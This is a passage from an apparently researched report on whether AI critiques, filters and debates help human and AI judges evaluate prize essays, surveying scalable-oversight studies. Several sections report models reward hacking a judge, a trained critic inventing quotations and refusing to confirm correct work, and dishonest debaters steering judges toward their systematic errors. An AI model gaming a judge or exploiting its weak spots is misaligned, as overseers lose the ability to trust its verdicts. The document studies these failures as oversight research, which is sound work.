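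The most direct evidence comes from *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), which is based on a game philosophy students play. One person defines a concept, another finds a case the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie". Then, for ten rounds, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a counterexample and another revised the definition.

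A counterexample is a small critique of a definition for including too much or too little. One definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". Opus 4.5's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Poker is still a game, so the objection works, and all five human raters accepted it. Under another definition, neighbours live in close proximity, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The raters rejected it because two miles can be close in the countryside.

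The raters were Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students. They judged 60 counterexamples from the early rounds and accepted 32% on average. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples. In 96 of the 108 cases where a rater and the model disagreed, the model accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected.

One of these disagreements was about children's make-believe, which Opus 4.5 gave as an example of a game without fixed rules. Four of the five raters said make-believe without rules isn't a game. Opus 4.5 defended its counterexample partly by citing how psychologists and game theorists classify make-believe. LMCA's raters would give no credit for this appeal to authority, but a judge who doesn't know the field might find it convincing.

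The human raters often disagreed with one another too. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of human raters, and was 0.42 between their majority verdict and Opus 4.5. The model could therefore distinguish better counterexamples from worse ones reasonably well, but it accepted too many of them.

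The counterexamples also got worse as the game went on. By Opus 4.5's generous standard, 69% of its objections to the original definitions were valid, but from the sixth round onwards only 17% to 30% were. Some decline is natural, because the first few repairs fix the obvious problems. But when three other models played for 50 rounds, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, while their accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. Drucker and Mahowald found that the models often responded to a counterexample by adding an exception to the definition.

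The prompt in every round was to give a counterexample, whether or not the definition still had a serious problem. A panel would do the same if it asked for a critique of every entry. Good entrants will usually have dealt with the obvious objections, so their essays may be more like the later definitions than the first ones. If so, critiques of the strongest entries would be the most likely to be bad.

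This study is limited as evidence about prize entries because finding a counterexample to a one-sentence definition is a much narrower task than criticising a whole essay. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't have people play the game under the same conditions, so we can't tell from their results whether philosophers would have done better. Models newer than Opus 4.5, such as Opus 5, may write better objections. The rise in the Conceptual Reasoning Index doesn't establish this, because the index doesn't test writing.

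### Critiques with and without a filter

The same 60 counterexamples give a rough idea of what a second AI could do for a panel. Suppose one copy of Opus 4.5 wrote all 60, and the panel discarded those that another copy judged invalid. Drucker and Mahowald report enough numbers to work out the result for an average human rater.

| What the panel reads | Counterexamples | Valid, according to an average rater | Share valid |
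|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | About 19 | 32% |
| Only those the filter accepts | 36 | About 17 | 47% |
| Only those the filter rejects | 24 | About 2 | 10% |

Without a filter, judges would reject about two of every three counterexamples. The filter would usefully spare them from reading 24 of the 60 while losing only about two good ones. But more than half of the rest would still be invalid, so judges could not assume an objection was sound because it passed the filter. A stricter filter might do better, since the model's main error was accepting invalid counterexamples.

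A panel could also ask for several critiques of each entry and show its judges only the one the filter rates highest. This works well if at least one of them is good. But if the entry is sound and all the critiques are worthless, the panel is choosing the one the filter overrates most, much as Cooper and colleagues' selection did. Suppose the filter gives 29% of worthless critiques a score of 0.9 or more, as the untrained Qwen model did with the AI-written ones. If its mistakes are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of five worthless critiques will score that high.

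Training the filter should help a great deal, but the 0% in the experiment doesn't rule out a small error rate. A filter that wrongly passes 5% of worthless critiques would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting 58 out of 58 worthless ones. At that rate, the chance that it passes at least one of five worthless critiques is about 23%. An organiser can reduce the risk by asking for fewer critiques and letting the filter reject all of them.

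Training the critic to pass the filter could make things worse again. The Qwen team wants to use judges like theirs to train models to reason better, but expects that those models may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead. If a panel's critic learned to do the same, its remaining bad critiques would tend to be ones the filter can't catch. The panel would be safer using a filter that wasn't used to train the critic, and having a person check a sample of the critiques it accepts and rejects.

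A filter can only remove critiques, so it can't add an objection that the critic didn't generate. If the critic misses the problem of how the two companies would define "irreversible", the judges will have to notice it themselves.

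## Do people judge better after reading AI arguments?

A critique that passes the filter is useful only if it leads judges to better verdicts. A judge might give a correct objection too much weight, or dismiss it. Researchers test this by giving judges questions with known answers and counting how often they are right after reading AI arguments. Most of these experiments test debate against consultancy.

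### Early experiments with a hidden text

The first results were discouraging. In two papers from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories they had not read in full. Judges who saw short arguments for a right answer and for a wrong one did no better than judges who saw no arguments, and a second round of counterarguments didn't help.

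*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports better results on the same kind of question. Experienced human debaters stood in for the AI systems. They could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the short quotations they chose to show. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single debater argued for the wrong answer half the time. The paper attributes many of the mistakes in consultancy to the consultant obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

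Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 60% of the time when they had only the question and the possible answers. They were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were arguing for the correct answer.

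These experiments hid the story from judges to imitate a person supervising an AI that knows more than they do. But this also means debaters can help just by quoting the story. If the question is why a character left home, and a letter halfway through the story gives the reason, a judge who can't see the story has to guess. Once a debater quotes the letter, the judge knows the answer without weighing any arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from debaters supplying evidence and not from judges evaluating it better.

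A prize panel, by contrast, can read the whole entry. If two debaters disagree about whether the two-key proposal limits how often the first system can resubmit a plan, a judge can check the text. Quoting the text won't settle the hard questions, which are about what follows from it.

The hidden-text results still apply to panels in two situations. First, a judge who skimmed a 5,000-word essay in triage may have missed a crucial paragraph, and a debater who quotes it would help in the same way as one who quotes the letter. Second, the judge may not know facts from outside the entry, such as the finding that different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. An AI that brings up such a fact gives the judge new evidence, provided the judge can check it.

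Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate without a hidden text by having weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones on several kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But when judges could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, add that in those results debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

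This matters for interpreting the later studies because consultancy is a weak baseline. Without a debate, a panel's judges would read the entry by themselves rather than listen to an AI that is wrong half the time.

Researchers at New York University asked people with no programming experience to judge which of two outputs a short program would produce, with AI models arguing for the right and wrong answers. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they abandoned the project after two pilots, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Those models are now more than two years old, and newer ones are much better at arguing for wrong answers.

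### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the hidden-text experiments had no reason to prefer either answer. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently when judges start with strong views, or when the question is political or ethical. Contest judges often have strong views, and the judges in Open Philanthropy's contest started with very different views on when AGI would arrive.

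Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a topic that already divided people, COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical ones, which a judge couldn't settle just by believing that masks work.

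Each judge gave an answer, took part in either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy, and then answered again. The judge could question the models, which could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Aid | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
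| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. The published version of the study added human judges on climate claims. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

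Judges' confidence also matched the outcomes more closely after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy.

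Consultancy did poorly on average, but its results depended heavily on whether the consultant argued for the truth. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when it did, and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant that argued for the truth 70% of the time, they would be right about as often as they were with debate. A single adviser that is usually right might therefore be better than a debate, although a panel would have to know how often it was right.

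An AI that objects to every entry is also arguing for an assigned side. The AI Worldviews Contest had six winners among 135 essays, so an AI that argued against every essay would have agreed with the panel's final decision more than 95% of the time. But it would have disagreed with the panel on all six winners, the essays the contest was meant to find. A one-sided critic's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it affects the judging of the best entries.

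Strong opinions remained hard to change. Among judges who started out wrong and at least 70% confident, only a third switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with about 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate had a clearer advantage among judges who started out right and at least 70% confident. After debate, 13% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 27% after consultancy.

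The gain from debate also took a fairly long time to produce. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so a seven-point improvement means one extra correct answer for roughly every 160 minutes of judging. Rahman and colleagues had no comparison group that spent the same time looking things up or reconsidering their answers. Such a group might have improved too. Emery Cooper thought her own improvement came mainly from taking a second look at her ratings.

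### Three groups who read the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues used ten topics that people were less likely to know or care about, such as 3D-printed organs, images of black holes and exascale computers, with ten specific questions on each. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong general beliefs roughly balanced.

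Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds, with speeches of at most 100 words. One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending the true statement said that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning such flights, and cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other had to argue that the government had only funded research and then given up because the technology wasn't viable.

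Among 92 people who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is unlikely to be chance. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. Two other groups read debates in the same way and answered again before a discussion, so pooling all three debate groups gives a better estimate.

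| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The combined gain is about 10 points, which is closer to Rahman and colleagues' result than the first group's 16 points is. It also doesn't depend on an unusually low starting point. After a debate, 35% of the people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 16% of those who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Consultancy changed more minds, but at about the same rate in both directions (41% to the right answer and 44% to the wrong one).

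Even so, the judges were right less than 60% of the time after the debates, on questions that a web search would often settle in a minute. The researchers had told them not to look anything up, which made sense for an experiment on supervising AI systems that know more than anyone can check, but prize judges are free to look things up.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned from a debate carried over to a related question. A fourth group read about one aspect of a topic, such as the supersonic ban, and then answered a question about another, such as an accident in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question before reading, but this difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it would help a panel judging several entries on the same subject, but one misleading debate could also affect several verdicts.

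Confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who reported at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% were that confident. A panel could accept the verdicts its judges are sure of and give the others a second reading. But Carro and colleagues measured this on factual questions, and a judge can be sure of a forecast for poor reasons.

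### What voting and discussion add

Most prizes have several judges, so it matters whether groups benefit more from a debate than individuals do. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and calculated how each group would have voted. Under simple majority voting, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

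Weighting the votes produced the highest final accuracy of any method in the human experiments, but it was correct for only two more of the 72 groups than simple majority voting. Both methods were correct for 14 more groups after the debate than before it.

Voting also added little. About 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. If three such judges made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. Voting would help more with better judges. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time.

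Discussing the question didn't clearly improve people's accuracy. In one of the larger groups, participants read the debate and then discussed the question in online chats of two to four people for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. When people discussed the question with two AI models, one on each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that increase could be chance.

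A real panel may get more from discussion than these strangers did. The strangers had all read the same 600 words about a subject they didn't know, so they had little to tell each other. On a prize panel, a philosopher may notice a gap in the argument, and an engineer may know that somebody has already tried the idea.

Discussion may also silence the one judge who is right. Carro and colleagues studied this using panels of three or seven AI models, not people, and told each model to start from either the true or the false general belief. After reading a debate, the models discussed it and answered again. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the judges in diverse panels were drawn at random from five models and had different demographic profiles.

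| AI panel | Judges in a correct minority who gave in | Judges in a wrong minority who came round |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges who were outnumbered but right gave up their answer more often than judges who were outnumbered and wrong corrected theirs. The diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. The difference between uniform and diverse panels is clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three. The diverse panels mixed both models and profiles, so it is unclear which mix was responsible.

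Results were worse when uniform panels of three had to agree on an answer. When two of the three judges started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% before the discussion to 81.9% after it. Panels seem to have been influenced more by which view had a majority than by which view was correct.

Copies of one model resemble each other far more than any five people do, so we can't use these figures to predict how often a human judge would give in. But judges recruited from one research community may also share many assumptions. Organisers can easily record each judge's vote before discussion starts, then ask anyone who later changes their mind which argument persuaded them.

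### When one critique is enough

Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested the speeches in a debate separately, so their results can't show which part of a debate helps. Elasky and colleagues did test the parts separately, with AI judges who could see both the problem and the proposed answer, as a prize panel can. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic.

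The critic could agree with the proposer, so the procedure was closer to a review than to the debates in the other studies, where one side always had to defend a false answer. Consultancy was also a fairer comparison here, because the proposer was defending its own solution.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

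| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

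The last two changes could be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, so the judge had little to gain from the critiques. The judges in those two pairs also checked less once a critic had given an opinion.

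Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairs, it is hard to separate these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability. An earlier study, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026), found no meaningful gain from debate with weaker models, such as GPT-5-mini arguing before GPT-5-nano. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, extends the later result to mathematics and describes a threshold of ability below which debate does not help judges.

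Where the critic helped, it mainly kept judges from approving wrong solutions. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than they did with consultancy, and they rejected about the same share of correct ones. This is encouraging for panels that worry about rejecting good entries. Letting a critic report that an entry is sound may avoid some of the harshness that critiques produced in OpenAI's experiment with summaries.

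Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues showed judges only the solution and that statement, the three successful judges gave the same verdict as with the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

A prize entry is already an argument for itself, much like the proposer's solution, so a judge who reads the two-key proposal and one critique has seen roughly what those judges saw. For most entries, a single critique from a critic that is allowed to find nothing wrong seems better than a full debate, because it is shorter and may help nearly as much.

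However, a false objection to a program is easier to expose than one to an essay. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input. With an essay, the judge may need someone to answer the critic. For example, a hurried judge might not see why the objection about deleting backups fails, but a one-sentence reply would explain why.

Some evidence suggests that hearing both sides helps judges more than hearing the sides respond to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), AI judges heard from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, in which the judge hears only one consultant. The setup resembles giving a panel a critique and a separately written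 steelman. But judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilful, and not as consultants did, so replies may become more valuable as AI systems improve.

Studies with human judges don't establish how many rounds of debate a panel needs. Judges in the Rahman and Carro studies improved after three rounds, but neither study tested one critique alone. Parrish's judges didn't improve after one or two rounds, but people wrote those arguments and the judges couldn't read the full story.

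A panel could start with one critique per entry and ask for a reply only when an objection would change the result. If the reply doesn't settle the objection, the panel can request more rounds on that point. If every entry got a full debate, most of the judges' extra reading would be about entries whose result was never in doubt.

Elasky and colleagues also suggest checking beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic reports. Panel organisers can easily check for verification by reading judges' written reasons to see whether they tested an objection or only repeated it. It is harder to check whether the critic is better than the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted far more of the philosophical counterexamples than the human raters did, so an expert judge might have learned little from its verdicts. A tired judge on the fortieth essay,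 or an expert reading outside their field, might learn more.

### Questions without a right answer

All these experiments used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that with a subjective question, researchers could measure whether a debate changed people's minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. They also note that the topics people feel most strongly about often have no objective answer, so the cases where judges' biases matter most are the hardest to test.

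The debate format also matters. Nearly all the experiments used free-form debate, in which the two sides write whatever they like within a word limit rather than follow the step-by-step rules that the mathematical results require. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. A panel would probably use free-form debate too, since few prize entries could be divided into steps that a judge can check one at a time.

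In the factual debates, one side always had to defend something false, which is where debate is supposed to have its advantage. The debater who denied that supersonic airliners were viable, for example, had to explain away Concorde. But in a debate about the two-key proposal, both sides can be telling the truth. One can say that a second system would catch some harmful plans, and the other that it would miss the best-disguised ones. The judge then has to decide which point matters more.

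If the truth doesn't favour either side, the debaters' own beliefs may decide the debate. In an earlier study that used subjective questions, Carro's group found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If a panel's model holds that safety plans based on several AI systems are hopeless, it might argue better against every such plan than for it, and the panel's verdicts would drift towards the model's opinion. Using a different model for each side might not prevent this, since models from different companies may share that opinion.

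The evidence applies most directly to the factual parts of a conceptual dispute. For example, a debate may well correct a judge who starts out wrong about whether today's models tend to miss the same harmful plans. None of these experiments measured whether AI arguments improve forecasts, such as whether companies would keep the two-key rule switched on, or value judgments, such as whether half the risk is still too much.

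Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that a critic could help with open-ended work by pointing out a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment. Researchers could test part of this with expert-rated arguments such as those in LMCA. Less experienced judges would rate a critique, see a debate about it, and rate it again, and researchers would check whether the new ratings were closer to those the experts settled on after discussion. This would measure agreement with the experts, who could all be wrong. Carro and colleagues plan a separate study of subjective questions, measuring things such as bias and fairness.

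## When do AI arguments mislead judges?

Debate made human judges more accurate on average, but some participants in Carro and colleagues' study abandoned a correct answer after reading a debate. Contest organisers need to know what causes such mistakes.

### Trusting the AI when in doubt

In a 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. This seemed to show that people can oversee an AI just by talking to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that part of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

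On factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Participants may have sent more messages when the questions were harder, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But it gives little support to the idea that people succeeded by cross-examining it.

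An invented example shows how this strategy can be mistaken for oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, getting about 70 right. A model gets 75% right on questions of every kind. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, together they get 85 right, more than either would alone. But the person catches none of the model's 15 mistakes on those 60 questions, and once the model also knows everything the person knows, the person no longer improves the score.

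Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering, and half of them also read AI-written arguments for both options. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with it and 73% for those who also read the arguments. The gap between 73% and 75% could be due to chance, but copying the model's answers would have worked at least as well.

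The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Next, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up when checking its answer.

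The participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, the participants did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." GPT-4's suggestions didn't help much. On the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

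A prize judge who can't think of a reply to an objection may make the same mistake. This would be easy to do with a conceptual proposal, since a web search will rarely find a rebuttal to an objection to an unpublished essay. Asking judges to write down their best reply, or having a second AI write one, would at least make them look for contrary arguments.

Recchia and colleagues tested lay people, old models and simple procedures, and they caution that their results are weak evidence about full debates. But they knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method beat a leading model that argued for its own answer. The debate experiments mostly compared debate with ordinary consultancy, which is easier to beat.

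### When checking a few claims makes things worse

An April 2026 experiment found that a little checking of an AI's claims could make judges less accurate. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, debated 106 questions about three invented continents, with one arguing for a wrong answer. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent. The judge, also an AI, could not see the description but could check whether it supported a particular claim by sending another model a few yes-or-no questions.

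| Claims the judge could check | Large judge wrong | Small judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The last row covers only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others. A judge that was still wrong 5% of the time would have about a 14% chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates.

The large judge's new mistakes came mostly from bad answers by the checking model. In one case, the description said that a government had paid a penalty and mentioned no dispute. The judge asked whether the text stated that the government had paid "without dispute". The checker answered no, and the honest debater lost credibility over a detail. The small judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's conclusion.

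A better checker would prevent many of the first kind of mistake, but human judges could easily make the second. Suppose a critic argues that the two-key proposal can't reduce the risk of disaster because the second system reviews only irreversible steps. The judge confirms from the entry that the critic has described the rule correctly, and accepts the conclusion too. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the steps most likely to cause a disaster are the irreversible ones. Judges can protect themselves by deciding which claim their verdict depends on before they check anything.

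Judges can also fail to account for a flaw that has already been pointed out to them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined 12 logic debates that its strongest AI judge got wrong. In 11, the judge made a logical error of its own, although the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* often went wrong by ending the debate too early. The paper suggests making judges wait for another round after the first, or after any change of mind.

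### Arguments aimed at a judge's weak spots

So far the mistakes have mostly been accidental, but a debater that is good at winning could seek them out. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that if a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards them.

A dishonest debater can mislead even a judge who is usually right, because debaters influence which small question the judge answers. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 2% of small questions. If a dishonest debater can steer the argument to any of 100 small questions, and the judge's errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. If the debater can tell which one, and the honest side can't steer away from it, the judge's 98% accuracy offers little protection. This works even if the honest debater knows exactly what is wrong, unlike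 obfuscated arguments, where nobody can find the mistake.

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, states the assumption that debate needs. If questions x come from some distribution μ, then

> chance that the judge is wrong about x ≤ ε

The post proposes letting the opponent overrule the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. With ideal debaters, the advocate then wins only with a case that would survive that many errors by the judge. But the result depends on which questions μ covers, because a judge who is rarely wrong about the questions people normally ask may often be wrong about the strange ones that skilled debaters would choose. Estimating ε is also hard without known right answers, although a panel could get a rough estimate by re-examining a sample of its verdicts at much greater length.

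Voudouris suggests a jury of several human judges as a partial remedy. A jury helps if its members tend to make different mistakes, but it can make a shared bias worse. If each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong about a question that plays to a common prejudice, and they otherwise err independently, a majority of five will be wrong 68% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85% of the time. Choosing judges from different fields would help more than adding more from the same field. Carro and colleagues' diverse AI panels resisted mistaken majorities better than their uniform ones. They report that Voudouris and two co-authors also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could reach, not just typical ones.

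There is some direct evidence that style can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and pick the culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

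The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, about as much as debate improved accuracy in the experiments with human judges. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant by itself. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

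Only 88 participants correctly identified which side had the altered style. Their verdicts favored that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues think noticing the style may have helped people discount it. Rejecting the argument could also have led people to notice the style, because participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may look harder for tricks in an argument they have just rejected.

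Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within each, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to judge. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, but they didn't test one.

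### Critics that learn to win

In Liu and colleagues' study, people told the AI to use these tactics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show that models can also learn to exploit a judge through training. They trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge didn't have the answers, but the researchers did, so they could tell when it was fooled.

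In the standard method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model wrote a solution and earned more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution. If a fraction r of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the rewards were

> solver: r
> critic: 1 − r

With the standard method, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It had learned tricks that won approval for wrong solutions, and by 30% of the way through training, one of these tricks appeared in about 90% of its responses. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the standard method and 77.3% when the reward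 came from an answer key. More importantly, it stayed near that peak instead of falling.

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. But the limit kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors, even when a longer explanation might have helped.

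Even a critic that is allowed to find nothing wrong may learn to object anyway. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because agreeing that a solution was correct lowered its reward. A panel therefore can't rely on the instructions alone and should test the critic on entries that its judges already consider sound.

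When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critic behaved worse. It often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although both sides also resorted to capital letters and bold text. If tired human judges are like the weakened judge, a reply may help most late in a long day.

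Persuading the judge of the truth was also hard. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately when trained with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. An AI may therefore correctly classify an entry as sound and still fail to convince the judge.

The experiment used AI judges and problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect that it may be much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones when a problem has no definite answer.

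### One critic for every entry

None of these experiments involved a contest, so the next two risks are inferences from them. One is that a critic used on every entry will repeat its blind spots. Suppose ten entries propose that AI systems supervise each other, and all ten underestimate how often those systems share faults. If the critic has an independent 20% chance of missing the flaw in each entry, it will miss about two, and the judges will probably notice the flaw in the others and look for it in every entry. If there is instead a 20% chance that the critic overlooks this type of flaw, it will catch the flaw in all ten entries or in none.

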